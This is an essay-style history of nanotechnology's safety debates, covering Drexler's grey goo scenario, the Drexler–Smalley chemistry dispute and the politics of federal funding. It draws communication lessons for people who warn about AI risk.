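# Nanotechnology's safety debates and their lessons for AI risk: framing and self-governance

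## Nanotechnology and its two meanings, 1986 to 2006

Nanotechnology is research and engineering at the scale of the nanometre, a billionth of a metre, where the working parts are single molecules or small clumps of atoms. Since the late 1980s the word has referred to two undertakings with little in common except scale. One is a proposal for molecule-sized machines that would build products by placing each molecule exactly where it belongs, and it came with a warning that such machines might copy themselves out of control. The other is a large, publicly funded branch of materials research that studies ordinary substances in very small pieces. It raised the more ordinary question of whether such small particles harm the people who make them or breathe them in.

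### Drexler's assembler

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler outlined the proposal for specialists in a 1981 journal article and for general readers in *Engines of Creation* (1986). The anniversary edition, *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2006), reprints the 1986 text with a letter in which he looks back on twenty years of argument about it.

Drexler described every existing technology as handling atoms in bulk. A flint-knapper chips stone and a chip-maker sprays atoms at a crystal, but neither controls where individual atoms go. Drexler called the alternative "molecular technology" or "nanotechnology", so "nanotechnology" first meant a method of controlling individual molecules.

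Drexler's evidence that the method could work was the living cell. Cells contain ribosomes, molecular machines that make proteins by reading instructions from a strand of RNA and joining amino acids in the order given. Drexler expected engineers to learn to design proteins, then to use protein machines to build tougher machines out of materials such as ceramic or diamond. This would eventually lead to the assembler, a machine that would hold a workpiece, bring a reactive molecule to a chosen spot and let the two bond, step after step, under the control of a molecular tape. A ribosome can only add amino acids to the end of a chain, but an assembler could add many kinds of molecule anywhere on the workpiece, and so, Drexler wrote, could build almost anything that natural law allows. He answered the objections that heat makes molecules jiggle and radiation breaks them by pointing out that the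 machinery of cells copes with both.

An assembler could build another assembler. A machine that can copy itself, including its own instructions, is a replicator, and Drexler thought replicators were the way to get enough assemblers to make anything large.

### The doubling example

Drexler estimated how fast a replicator could copy itself. The assembler would contain about a million atoms. Extra arms, a tape reader, chemical processors and a simple computer brought the total to under 150 million, which he rounded up to a billion to leave a margin for error. He assumed the replicator would handle a million atoms per second, roughly the rate at which a fast enzyme processes molecules. It could therefore copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about seventeen minutes, which is about as long as a bacterium takes to divide.

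Each copy can also copy itself, so the number of machines doubles every 1,000 seconds, reaching 2^(*t*/1000) after *t* seconds. Ten hours (36,000 seconds) allows 36 doublings, which produces about 68.7 billion machines. If a single machine did all the copying, it would make only 36 copies in that time, and a century's output would amount to a speck. Drexler went on to say that the doubling machines would weigh a ton in less than a day and outweigh the Earth in less than two days.

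These figures are easy to check. A billion carbon atoms weigh about 2 × 10^-17 kilograms, so the 68 billion machines of the tenth hour would weigh little more than a milligram in total. Nearly all the alarming growth comes at the end, with the total reaching a ton after about 66 doublings, at around 18 hours, and the mass of the Earth after 138, at around 38 hours.

The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes an unlimited supply of raw material. Drexler put his replicator in a bottle of chemicals and finished the passage by saying that all this would happen only "if the bottle of chemicals hadn't run dry long before". If the bottle held a kilogram of usable ingredients, growth would stop between the 55th and 56th doublings, after about fifteen and a half hours, with a kilogram of machines. The example also leaves out waste heat, though Drexler conceded elsewhere in the chapter that cooling would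 limit how fast assemblers could work. The clause about the bottle is easily dropped. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a technical survey by two researchers sympathetic to the idea, reprinted the example but ended the quotation at the ton, which left the clause out.

### Grey goo in the 1986 book

The doubling example therefore describes no danger by itself. A dangerous replicator would have to leave the bottle and feed on whatever is outside it, and Drexler introduced one seven chapters later, in "Engines of Destruction". He argued that life is stuck with the machinery evolution gave it, while engineers could start from better parts. Artificial "plants" with leaves no better than the solar cells of the day might crowd out real ones. Tough artificial "bacteria" that ate anything could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days".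 People who followed the subject already called this grey goo. The replicators need not be grey or gooey, but the name was meant to convey that they could outcompete life and still be less interesting than crabgrass. Drexler concluded that "we cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers".

In the same chapter, he also warned that governments might use replicators as weapons or for surveillance, and that advanced artificial intelligence could displace humanity if people did not prepare for it.

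He also spent several pages on prevention. Laboratories could keep early replicators behind multiple walls, or in space. Designers could build in a counter that stops the copying after a fixed number of generations, or make the replicator depend on a synthetic "vitamin" not found in nature. They could also give it redundant copies of its instructions and a way to repair them, so that it could not mutate and evolve. In the longer run he wanted "active shields", defensive machines that would hunt dangerous replicators much as an immune system hunts germs. He argued against trying to ban the research because a ban would stop only the countries that obeyed it and give the others the lead.

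In the 2006 letter, Drexler blamed the later uproar on a misreading of *Engines*, where he had explained why sensible designs would be "useful but harmless". He was partly right, but the book also describes the biosphere turning to dust, and readers did not need to misread it to find that.

### The Foresight Institute

Drexler co-founded the Foresight Institute in the year the book came out, as a non-profit to prepare society for the technologies he was predicting. In its own history, the institute describes its purpose as securing the benefits of such technologies while avoiding careless or malicious misuse. It published newsletters and, from October 1989, held research conferences that brought in chemists, protein designers and people who worked on imaging single atoms. In 1993 it began awarding prizes named after the physicist Richard Feynman, who had suggested in a 1959 talk that nothing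 in physics forbids moving things atom by atom.

For a time, the idea received attention in Washington. *It's a Small, Small World*, in Reason magazine, describes Drexler's June 1992 testimony to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Al Gore, who would soon become Bill Clinton's running mate. Gore had clearly read about the subject. When he asked how long it would take, Drexler answered, with some reluctance, that major applications within fifteen years would not surprise him. Many scientists thought this absurd. A Princeton chemist called it "hand-waving" and likened it to science fiction.

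Drexler published his technical case the same year in *Nanosystems*, which grew out of his doctoral thesis at MIT. By then he and his colleagues were moving away from swarms of free-floating assemblers, which further analysis had shown to be needlessly complicated. The later design was a desktop factory, roughly the size of a microwave oven, that would turn pure industrial chemicals into finished goods. Such a factory would not need to copy itself or survive outdoors. The terms molecular manufacturing and molecular nanotechnology refer to either version of this proposal. Nobody had built an assembler by 2006.

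### The second meaning

Meanwhile, other researchers had been getting results at the same scale by other methods. In 1985 Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University in Houston, and his colleagues vaporised graphite with a laser and found a new form of carbon, a hollow ball of sixty atoms that they named the buckyball. The discovery of a related form, the nanotube, a pipe of carbon one layer thick, followed. These forms excited chemists because they behaved unlike familiar carbon. The buckyball could insulate, conduct, or superconduct, depending on what it was mixed with. Chemists wrote some 1,400 papers on the buckyball and its relatives within a few years. In 1989 a team at IBM dragged 35 xenon atoms across a surface to spell out the company's initials.

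Substances like these are nanomaterials, which are ordinary matter in particles or structures of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. At that size, matter can behave differently than it does in bulk. Making nanomaterials does not require an assembler or control over individual molecules. Buckyballs, for example, form by themselves under the right conditions.

The two camps were on good terms at first. Smalley told the magazine Reason that he was a fan of Drexler's and had given copies of his books to Rice's governors while arguing for a nanotechnology programme there. The university announced the programme in 1993. According to Drexler, people who had long worked on thin coatings, small particles or advanced transistors found that interest in their work multiplied once they called it nanotechnology. Drexler had a grievance and may have been biased, but the relabelling he describes would have been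 natural.

The second meaning acquired an official definition and a budget in January 2000, when President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), a research programme across several federal agencies. He did so at the California Institute of Technology, where Feynman had given his talk forty years earlier, an interval the American Physical Society (APS) noted in its report. Clinton's *Remarks on Science and Technology Investments* (2000) open by thanking Gore, by then vice president, in his absence for helping to keep the country ahead in science.

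The idea had come up through the ordinary budget process. According to an interview in Semiconductor Digest, the budget director had set aside money for new or enlarged programmes, White House policy offices proposed candidates, and Clinton liked this one enough to keep it in his State of the Union address when his speechwriters tried to cut it for length.

*President Clinton's Budget Makes Investments in National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2000), a White House fact sheet from the day of the announcement, describes Clinton's request that Congress raise federal spending on nanotechnology by 84 per cent, from $270 million to $497 million, for the 2001 fiscal year. The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of American university research, would get the largest share, $217 million, and the Departments of Defense and Energy would get about $100 million each. About 70 per cent of the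 new money would go to universities. The plan set aside $28 million, under six per cent of the total, for a category that combined ethical, legal and social questions with workforce training.

The purpose of the money depended on which definition one read. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia joins national charge into 21st century nanotechnology revolution*, a press release from one of the government laboratories that stood to benefit, defined the field by size, as work on structures of 1 to 100 nanometres, whether scientists placed the atoms or let them assemble themselves. That definition covered nearly all the chemists and materials scientists who wanted to be included. The White House summary on the website of NITRD (2000), the federal programme for computing research, described the field more grandly as "the ability to manipulate individual atoms and molecules". The public heard something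 close to what Drexler had promised, but the initiative funded work that fit the size definition. Drexler complained in 2006 that the initiative's founders had not invited a single speaker on molecular manufacturing or spent any money on it.

### Joy's essay

About seven weeks after the Caltech speech, grey goo reached a much larger audience through a long essay in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*, a magazine usually cheerful about technology. The essay's author, Bill Joy, was the chief scientist and a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Markoff (2000) pointed out in a news story on the essay that warnings like Joy's usually came from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream. Joy, by contrast, had written an early version of the Unix operating system and co-chaired a presidential commission on information technology.

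Joy (2000) recounts in *Why the future doesn't need us* that he read *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s and felt calm about the future afterward. Physicists then persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work, or at least not soon, and he went back to software. In the summer of 1999 a physicist friend told him that electronic circuits made from single molecules had become practical. Joy reread *Engines* and was dismayed at how little he had remembered of its section on dangers. He now judged the dangers greater than Drexler had, found some of the proposed safeguards naive, and thought it quite likely that the breakthrough to assemblers would come within twenty years.

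Joy grouped nanotechnology with genetic engineering and robotics. He argued that building a nuclear weapon had required rare materials and closely guarded information, at least for a time, so few could do it. The newer technologies needed only knowledge, which put mass destruction within reach of small groups or even individuals. They also shared what Joy called a dangerous amplifying factor, because their products could copy themselves and one replicator could become many, while a bomb goes off only once. He quoted Drexler's grey goo passage at length and added that such an end could come from "a simple laboratory accident".

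As a remedy, he proposed "relinquishment", meaning that scientists should give up some lines of research, and even the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. This went well beyond what Drexler had asked for, and was close to what Drexler had argued would fail. Colleagues in the industry were unpersuaded. Nathan Myhrvold, on leave as Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Markoff that people had been making apocalyptic predictions about technology for as long as technology had existed.

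### *Prey*

Michael Crichton, the author of *Jurassic Park*, brought the subject to readers beyond the audience of *Wired* with his novel *Prey*. It went on sale on 25 November 2002 with an announced first printing of two million copies. The publisher promoted it with network talk shows, a seven-city tour, and an article by Crichton in a Sunday supplement with millions of readers (McCray 2013, *Let Us Prey*). The book became a number-one bestseller.

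In the novel, a company called Xymos, working in the desert with secret military money, makes tiny robots that gather into swarms. One swarm gets loose and hunts people. Crichton opened with a quotation from Drexler, cited him in an introduction, and listed him twice in a bibliography, so readers could easily assume the science was Drexler's. But Crichton's swarm reproduces in the wild and adapts to the desert, abilities that Drexler had said designers could and should leave out.

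Crichton was sincere about the warning. He told Publishers Weekly (2002) that the technology would need serious worldwide regulation and that people tend "to put up the traffic light after the fatal accident". The day before publication, the programmer Hal Finney briefly described the plot on a mailing list for technology optimists. In that post, *Michael Crichton's deadly nanotech novel Prey*, Finney (2002) complained that the book was the last thing they needed.

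Many Americans probably first heard of nanotechnology from the novel *Prey*. McCray cites a survey from as late as 2006 in which 42 per cent had heard nothing about nanotechnology and another 27 per cent only a little. When asked what nanotechnology was, McCray's father, who had picked the novel off his shelf, described tiny machines that scientists were trying to build and that might take over. By then the federal programme had been funding mostly materials research for several years.

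### Two terms and some dates

Catastrophe framing means presenting a technology chiefly through a vivid picture of the worst it could do. *Prey* and much of Joy's essay fit this description. *Engines of Creation* is harder to classify, because most of the book is about abundance, medicine and space travel, and Joy's own experience shows that a careful reader could finish it and forget the dangers.

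Self-governance means rules that researchers or companies write for themselves and that no law enforces. An early example in nanotechnology is the Foresight Guidelines, a voluntary code for developers of molecular manufacturing. The promises AI companies now make about managing the risks of their own models are also a form of self-governance.

The events in dispute, in order:

- 1986: Drexler publishes *Engines of Creation* and co-founds the Foresight Institute.
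- 1992: Drexler testifies to Gore's subcommittee and publishes *Nanosystems*.
- 1999–2000: The Foresight Institute draws up and releases the Foresight Guidelines.
- January 2000: Clinton announces the NNI.
- April 2000: *Wired* publishes Joy's essay.
- November 2002: *Prey* goes on sale.
- January 2003: The ETC Group, a small Canadian organisation that had campaigned against genetically modified food, attacks nanotechnology in a report called *The Big Down*. Prince Charles and the astronomer Martin Rees also voice alarm around this time.
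- December 2003: A chemistry magazine prints an exchange in which Smalley, no longer an admirer, tells Drexler that assemblers cannot work. In the same week a new Act gives the NNI a basis in law.
- 2005: The National Science Foundation funds two university centres to study nanotechnology's place in society.
- 2006: A National Research Council committee, reviewing the NNI at Congress's request, examines the technical case for molecular manufacturing and calls for experiments. Britain opens a voluntary reporting scheme, which asks firms to tell the government what nanomaterials they make and what they know of the risks.

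## The view that grey goo discredited the people who warned of it

Drexler is the main advocate of the view that grey goo, the most memorable part of the warning about nanotechnology, discredited the people who gave it. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, a short article for Times Higher Education, Drexler (2004) explained that in 1986 he had worried the public would fall for the technology's benefits, such as a cure for cancer, and ignore the dangers. So he sketched a worst case, which he expected to cause some discomfort. He did not expect swarms of "self-replicating nanobugs" to become most people's idea of nanotechnology, or scientists in other fields to distance themselves from this idea by denying that his machines could work.

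### Drexler's account of the damage

According to Drexler, the trouble began when science fiction, films and video games took up the replicator passage. The crudest versions spread fastest, and people soon took "nanotechnology" to mean tiny robots that would work miracles and then consume the world.

Scientists who needed public money came next, and in the 2006 letter Drexler gives two reasons they disliked the popular picture. Researchers who worked on particles and coatings could not deliver the promised miracles, and they had no intention of releasing ravenous swarms. They saw his proposal and the films as "a single blob of inflammatory ideas". Dismissing all of it as nonsense removed both the false hopes and the false fears, which was convenient for the funders. The abstract of Drexler (2004), *Nanotechnology*, is more direct about money. It describes a coalition that first stretched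 the word "nanotechnology" to cover almost anything small, then tried to narrow it to exclude molecular manufacturing, partly for fear that public worry about dangers would interfere with research funding.

According to the Foresight Institute, Joy's essay of April 2000 threatened government funding, and Smalley responded in Scientific American in September 2001 by arguing that the idea was impossible. *The Nanotechnology Revolution*, a 2003 article in the technology and society journal The New Atlantis, similarly reports that mainstream researchers feared what Drexler was saying would make their own modest work look fantastical or hazardous.

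The dates fit this account poorly. The same article quotes written testimony from 1999, the year before Joy's essay, in which Smalley told a congressional subcommittee that Drexler's version was "just a dream". The Princeton chemist's "hand-waving" remark was even earlier. Joy may have made the denials louder and more useful to those making them, but he did not start them. The claim about Smalley's motive also comes from the side he was attacking.

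The last stage in Drexler's account is exclusion. He wrote that molecular manufacturing became "a taboo subject for a decade" in the United States, and that the NNI's founders avoided any suggestion on their website that anyone should consider it. Other sources describe a similar atmosphere. According to *Support for Nanobots Shrinking* (2003), colleagues were treating Drexler like "the crazy uncle in the attic". In the same article, Kevin Ausman, who ran a nanotechnology centre at Smalley's university, said that he ruled nothing out for the 22nd or 23rd century, but that nobody had even the beginning of a coherent plan. The head of the industry's American trade group publicly lumped "Drexlerians" with people who live in their mothers' basements, and lost his job in 2004 after months of such remarks. Miller, who attended a conference on the implications of nanotechnology in 2003, recalls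 learning that the organisers had wanted Drexler to attend but had not got him.

Drexler complains that people dismissed the serious questions along with the silly ones. He had wanted them to discuss strategic competition between countries that possessed such factories. *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (a newer name for molecular manufacturing), a 2015 overview by the American charity evaluator GiveWell, suggests that few did. GiveWell's researchers heard that little of the academic work on the ethics and law of nanotechnology touched the subject. They found a few small non-profits working on it. The largest, the Foresight Institute, took in about $814,000 in 2013. By comparison, the federal budget for 2015 gave the NNI more than $1.5 billion.

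The exclusion was real, but it is harder to say whether grey goo caused it. Part of Drexler's own account counts against his view. He wrote that after his 2003 exchange with Smalley, vocal rejection "fell out of fashion" and young researchers felt free to speak of ambitious goals. If fear of the image had been the main obstacle, some money should have followed. But a later article in The New Atlantis found that no federal research money had gone to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, not even for the exploratory experiments that the National Research Council had urged in 2006. GiveWell found no focused effort in 2015 either. The stigma may have outlasted the open hostility, or the larger obstacle may have been something else, such as the difficulty of the science.

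### A factory with no replicators

Drexler's fullest attempt to undo the damage was "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", a paper he wrote with Chris Phoenix, research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small advocacy group. The journal Nanotechnology published it on 9 June 2004.

The paper starts with the problem of making enough molecule-sized machines to build anything large, which replicators were meant to solve. In 1986, Drexler had proposed assemblers modelled on living cells, each carrying all it needed to copy itself. According to *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), a press release from the journal's publisher, such a device could run wild only if it held complete instructions for building itself, could turn living matter into raw material, could move around, and had no built-in limits.

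Phoenix and Drexler argued that manufacturing requires none of this. In their factory, an outside computer stores the instructions and sends them to the tools. The tools are simple arms, fixed in place, that pass parts along like robots on an assembly line. Someone has to supply purified chemicals. An arm removed from the factory could do nothing, and the factory itself could not move around. The abstract adds that such systems would have no ability to "undergo incremental mutation", presumably because no machine in the factory carries its own plans, so none can pass on a copying error.

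The tools make products by working in stages. In the version Drexler published in 1992, as Freitas and Merkle describe it, the first machines sort small molecules out of a solution, and ten stages of progressively larger machines then join small parts into bigger ones. Together they make an object of about a kilogram, roughly 20 centimetres across, in about an hour.

The number of factories can still double repeatedly until something stops it, because one factory can make the parts of another. Phoenix and Drexler called this "autoproduction" to distinguish it from self-replication. Drexler gives a rough calculation in *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), notes published by the American grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Parts that move at 10 centimetres per second and sit a nanometre apart pass a given point 100 million times a second. He cuts that by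 a factor of 100 to be cautious, which leaves a million operations per second for each device. At that rate, a factory a metre across could make the parts for another in about 1,000 seconds, if it had enough power and cooling.

That is the same doubling time he gave the replicator in 1986. Ten doublings would turn one factory into about a thousand in under three hours. The 2004 design removes the possibility of escape, because each doubling needs a person to provide chemicals, electricity and cooling.

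Drexler told the BBC that a runaway replicator was "well within the realm of physical law", and the paper's abstract states that building anything like one "can and should be prohibited". He argued that no sensible manufacturer would bother, since replicators are harder to make and worse at the job. This is a good argument about manufacturers, but it doesn't address deliberate misuse by someone who wants the damage, as The New Atlantis had pointed out the year before with terrorists and enemy states in mind. According to GiveWell, Phoenix thought it likely that somebody would eventually try.

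Both men considered ordinary weapons the nearer danger. Phoenix warned of "powerful non-replicating weapons in unprecedented quantity, leading to an arms race or war". A factory that copies itself and runs on common materials would let a small group, or a country with little industry, produce arms on a large scale. GiveWell guessed that new drones and easily made centrifuges for enriching uranium would be among the worst products. As a safeguard, Drexler proposed a restricted factory that could make only a narrow range of things. He described ensuring that people built only such factories as mainly an institutional problem.

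Nobody has built either kind of machine, and "inherently safe", the abstract's phrase, describes a design on paper.

The Foresight Institute changed its emphasis along with its founder. In the press release accompanying the article, Foresight Institute's *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004), its president, Christine Peterson, urged people to think less about runaway replicators and more about using the technology to improve health, restore the environment and prevent aggression. Her successor, Scott Mize, moved further away from the subject of replicators. In The New Atlantis' *Nano News, Robot Nurses, Racing Sperm, etc* that summer, he said he wanted the institute to be more relevant to "pressing nanotechnology issues of the current day", such as clean water and HIV.

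### How far the correction travelled

The 2004 paper came eighteen years after *Engines of Creation*, but Drexler had made the substance of its correction much earlier. In a 1990 passage quoted by The New Atlantis, he compared simple replicators to cars, which need petrol, oil and brake fluid and could not start living off "tree sap" by accident. A replicator built for a vat would depend on its supplies in the same way. The factory design followed in 1992. Neither displaced the image of grey goo, and in 2000 Joy quoted the 1986 passage. The 2004 paper differed from the earlier work in that it focused on grey goo and was publicised with press releases.

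The press did pick it up. ETC Group's *Nanotech News in Living Colour* (2004) collected the headlines, among them "Civilisation safe as nanobot threat fades" in the Guardian. The campaigners' complaint that journalists had completely missed the warning about weapons is too harsh on the reporters, though not on the headline writers. The BBC story, Rincon (2004), *Nanotech guru turns back on 'goo'*, reports that Phoenix and Drexler considered new weapons a far more serious threat than grey goo. Drexler complained about the Sydney Morning Herald, which had him saying there was nothing to fear and then, two sentences later, that there was something worse to fear.

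The response of careful readers to the paper is more telling. The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering, Britain's leading scientific and engineering academies, published a major report on nanotechnology later that year. Its paragraph on tiny machines that build things atom by atom, which GiveWell reprints, places fears of grey goo in "the realm of science fiction" and cites Phoenix and Drexler as proof that Drexler "has since retracted his position". Drexler had retracted only a design and an emphasis. The paragraph doesn't mention weapons or arms races, the subjects the paper was meant to raise.

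Meanwhile, the grey goo image persisted. In April 2005 Lord Broers, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, was still rebutting it in one of his Reith lectures on BBC radio, according to BBC News' *Lecture sings praises of nanotech* (2005). In January 2008 the trade site Nanowerk posted the BBC's 2004 story about Drexler's change of mind as though it were news (*Nanotechnology guru turns back on goo*). A month later Drexler corrected the record again in a comment under an article in a nanobiotechnology journal. In that comment, *No gooey nonsense* (2008), he called the scenarios "popular fantasies" that had grown out of a few quite different statements in his book. He had been franker in 2004, when he admitted to having sketched a worst case on purpose.

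The correction therefore reached newspaper readers quickly, as "grey goo is off". Four years later, it still had not reached some professional writers on nanotechnology. It is unclear how much of it the general public took in, but an opinion piece in a physics journal had to compete with a novel that had a first printing of two million.

### Advice for people who warn about AI

Asked what he would do differently, Drexler said he would still have described the risks, because he thought it irresponsible to describe the benefits without them. But he would have picked a less catchy name than "grey goo", such as "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication". He would also have described the factory sooner, so that people pictured a bulky machine with a fan and small rubber feet. And he would have emphasized what people might choose to do with the technology, because he had come to see accidents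 as the lesser danger.

Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, drew a related lesson for Open Philanthropy, which was deciding how to support research on risks from advanced AI and chose its cases partly because they resembled that field. He compared molecular manufacturing with cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them. Advocates of both sought a popular audience before they had done much technical work, and they dismissed established scientists in neighbouring fields, who then worked to keep them out. He did not list grey goo among the causes. He was also very uncertain that any of this mattered, since doubts about whether the technology could work might be the whole explanation.

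On this advice, someone worried about AI would give the scenario a dull name, describe systems as engineers actually build them, do the technical work before seeking publicity, and stay on good terms with the researchers whose field they criticize. Most of this requires little sacrifice. The advice to lead with misuse is harder to apply to AI. Drexler could give the accident less emphasis because he had an engineering argument that nobody needed to build the dangerous machine. Someone who has no such argument, and who thinks an AI system might escape human control without anyone intending it, would leave out their main concern by following that advice.

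Drexler himself became more cautious over time. In the 2015 conversation, whose participants included Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, Drexler worried that even a discussion centred on arms control would frame molecular manufacturing badly. He preferred to start from its uses in energy, medicine and agriculture. Taken that far, the advice leaves very little room to warn about risks.

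The usual reply is that people who warn of a danger cannot control which image spreads, and there is considerable evidence for this. The 1986 chapter covered weapons and surveillance and included several pages on safeguards, but readers remembered the goo. Crichton altered the machines themselves. World Wide Words, a website about language, explains the term through Joy's warning and mentions only in brackets that Drexler invented it. The 2003 article in The New Atlantis, which is sympathetic to Drexler, even prints Joy's line about "a simple laboratory accident" inside a quotation from *Engines of Creation*.

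Opponents also influence which image survives. When the ETC Group searched the web in June 2004 for pages mentioning Drexler, Crichton and fear of goo, it found 60, of which only two treated grey goo as a serious threat. None came from People, Time, Newsweek or USA Today, and many came from the industry's trade press, scientific journals and testimony by scientists. The search terms favoured specialist pages, and the group had its own reasons to blame the industry. Still, the result fits Drexler's complaint that the image was convenient for people who wanted to dismiss him.

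The reply does not account for Drexler's own choices, though. He could not have stopped Crichton, but he chose to print the name "grey goo", and he conceded that a duller one would have had "a lower profile", which would have meant less ridicule and probably fewer readers. He also chose the timing. He published the factory design in 1992 in a textbook full of equations, but the short paper that addressed grey goo directly came twelve years later, after both Joy's essay and *Prey*.

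## The view that chemistry and competition for funds decided the outcome

Drexler's exclusion may have had little to do with grey goo. His proposal could have failed because the chemistry was wrong, or far harder than he thought. Alternatively, established scientists could have wanted the word "nanotechnology" and the funding attached to it for themselves, and excluded the person who had made the word popular. Both explanations appear in four letters that Chemical and Engineering News, the magazine of the American Chemical Society, printed on 1 December 2003 as a debate between Drexler and Smalley.

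### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley was a formidable opponent, having won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for the discovery of the buckyball and spent a decade arguing for a national research programme. He published his technical objections in *Scientific American* in September 2001, and the philosopher Otávio Bueno quotes the central passages in *The Drexler-Smalley Debate on Nanotechnology*.

Smalley first calculated that a single assembler placing a billion atoms per second would need 19 million years to make 30 grams of anything, so assemblers would have to copy themselves. If each contained a billion atoms, it could make a copy in one second. After a minute there would be 2^60 of them, about a billion billion, making 50 kilograms of product every second. Smalley accepted this argument, which is Drexler's doubling argument of 1986 with machines working a thousand times faster, but he denied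 that even one such machine could work.

Smalley argued that a machine that built things by placing atoms would have to control every atom near the point of reaction, because moving one atom affects its neighbours. That would take many fingers. Fingers are also made of atoms, so they cannot shrink below a certain size, and a space a nanometre across has no room for them all. He called this the fat fingers problem. The second problem, which he called sticky fingers, was that a finger's atoms would bond to the atom it was carrying, so it would often be unable to let go in the right place.

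Drexler answered in an open letter in April 2003, which the magazine reprinted to start the debate. He wrote that no assembler he had proposed had fingers of this sort. His assemblers would carry a reactive molecule to a chosen place and let it react there. The atoms in a molecule are already bonded to one another, so nothing has to grip them separately, and enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry without fingers. Drexler was right on this point. Smalley had attacked a machine that Drexler had not designed, though the mistake was easy to make because people, including Clinton at Caltech, had spoken loosely of arranging atoms one by one.

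### Enzymes, water and control

Smalley then changed his argument. He granted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but asked where the machine would get its enzymes, how it would hold them and how it would detect a damaged one. He wrote that enzymes work only in water and that living things cannot make a crystal of silicon, or steel, or titanium, so a machine that used enzymes would have the same limits. A machine that worked without water would need chemistry as selective as an enzyme's, which had "eluded us for centuries".

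Drexler replied that his factory contained no enzymes and no cells. Its arms would bring molecules together directly, a method he called machine-phase chemistry. In a liquid, molecules collide at random, so a chemist can target one site only if it is more reactive than the others. A machine could choose the site by position. It would also keep the molecules away from anything else they might react with, and could hold them at the best angle while their own vibrations knocked them together more than a trillion times a second. Drexler claimed that well-chosen reactions could run at about a million steps per second, as reliably as the switching in a computer. If a step gave the wrong product, the designer would change the conditions or pick a different target.

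Bueno complains that Drexler took up neither half of the dilemma and went back to mechanics. This is a little harsh, because Drexler did point out that chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond by ordinary reactions in solution or from vapour, and Smalley himself had made the buckyball from vapour. Smalley was also mistaken about enzymes. Foresight Institute's *Is the Revolution Real?* cites a 1984 paper in Science by Zaks and Klibanov, who found that many enzymes keep working in organic solvents without water. A few can even act on vapours, without any liquid.

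But Smalley cared most about control, and an enzyme that works in a solvent does not show that a robot arm can do what an enzyme does. His best argument is in his last letter. Reacting molecules have to pass through a particular series of arrangements to form the product, and each atom can stray from that path in several directions. An arm that pushes two molecules together controls only a few of those directions. A reaction will occur, he wrote, "but most of the time it won't be the reaction you want". He expected very few reactions to work reliably this way.

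Drexler's side had at least one entry for the list, and the magazine printed a picture of it. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist who worked with Drexler's group, had calculated with a colleague how a tool might add carbon to a diamond surface. The tool brings up a small carbon-bearing molecule, which bonds to the surface. The tool then twists by 90 degrees to break one of the two bonds between itself and the carbon, and pulls away to break the other. The twist and pull are an answer to the sticky fingers problem because they release the carbon from the tool. Neither Drexler nor Smalley discussed this in his letters.

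Both men also left much unanswered. Drexler never said how many such steps he had, and on errors and broken parts he mostly referred Smalley to *Nanosystems*. Smalley did not address any of the book's calculations. He ended by treating Drexler's failure to supply a working strategy as a tacit admission that the idea could not work, but people often lack a plan for things that later prove possible. He also did not reply to either of Drexler's two requests for an independent scientific review.

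Bueno thinks the two men disagreed because they used different standards. Drexler, an engineer, counted a device as feasible if no physical law forbade it. Smalley, a chemist, wanted something that a laboratory could at least in principle produce and detect. Bueno leans towards Smalley because both men agreed that nobody could build an assembler without instruments such as probe microscopes, which feel or image a surface with a very fine tip. That is a good reason to run experiments, but it gives little indication of how they would come out.

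### A critic who had read the book

Richard Jones, a physicist at the University of Sheffield who wrote a book and a blog called *Soft Machines*, made the more careful case against Drexler. In Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, he begins by conceding most of what Smalley denied. He accepts that machines can work on single molecules, because cells are full of them, that *Nanosystems* contains no obvious errors, and that its proposals do not plainly break physical laws. He objects that Drexler left many vital components as "black boxes", and that the physics of very small things would make the rest much harder than Drexler's supporters thought.

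Part of the trouble is heat. Surrounding molecules constantly jostle parts a few nanometres across, an effect called Brownian motion. In Soft Machines' *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, from 2005, Jones asked for computer simulations of reasonably complex machines at realistic temperatures, with both the mechanism and its mounting free to shake. Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use?* quotes an interviewer who later put it to Jones that the supposedly hard parts would be more like rubber and would sit in constant turbulence.

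Friction is the next problem. When a machine shrinks a thousandfold in every direction, its ratio of surface to volume rises a thousandfold, so the forces between surfaces begin to dominate. Many of the mechanical devices that engineers shrink towards this scale fail because their parts rub and then stick permanently. Drexler's supporters expected to avoid this with atomically perfect surfaces in a sealed interior that no stray molecule could enter, an expectation Jones called an article of faith.

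He also saw no route from existing technology to the factory. Drexler wanted to start with proteins and other soft materials, but nobody knew how to get from those to hard ones. Freitas and Merkle wanted to go straight to diamond. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, Phoenix's group, thought a working fabricator within a decade was plausible, but Jones thought this highly implausible even if scientists already understood all the underlying physics.

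Jones's most damaging point concerns the living cell, which had been Drexler's main evidence since 1986. Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* describes Drexler's claim that engineers, with better materials than evolution had, ought to do much better. But in cells, proteins move by changing shape and molecules get around by being knocked about, without small versions of factory machinery such as pipes or conveyors. Cells therefore prove that some powerful nanotechnology is possible, but not that Drexler's version is.

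A defender of Drexler replied to part of this in *The hard limits of hard nanotech*, a LessWrong post, pointing out that probe microscopes have placed atoms precisely at room temperature for decades despite the jostling. That is fair evidence about positioning, but a single sharp tip on a large instrument has none of the small sliding parts that worried Jones. Philip Moriarty, a Nottingham physicist who debated the designs at length with Phoenix, commented on Jones's blog that in the fifteen years since IBM arranged xenon atoms, nobody had carried out one building step of the kind *Nanosystems* describes, and that he knew of no group trying to.

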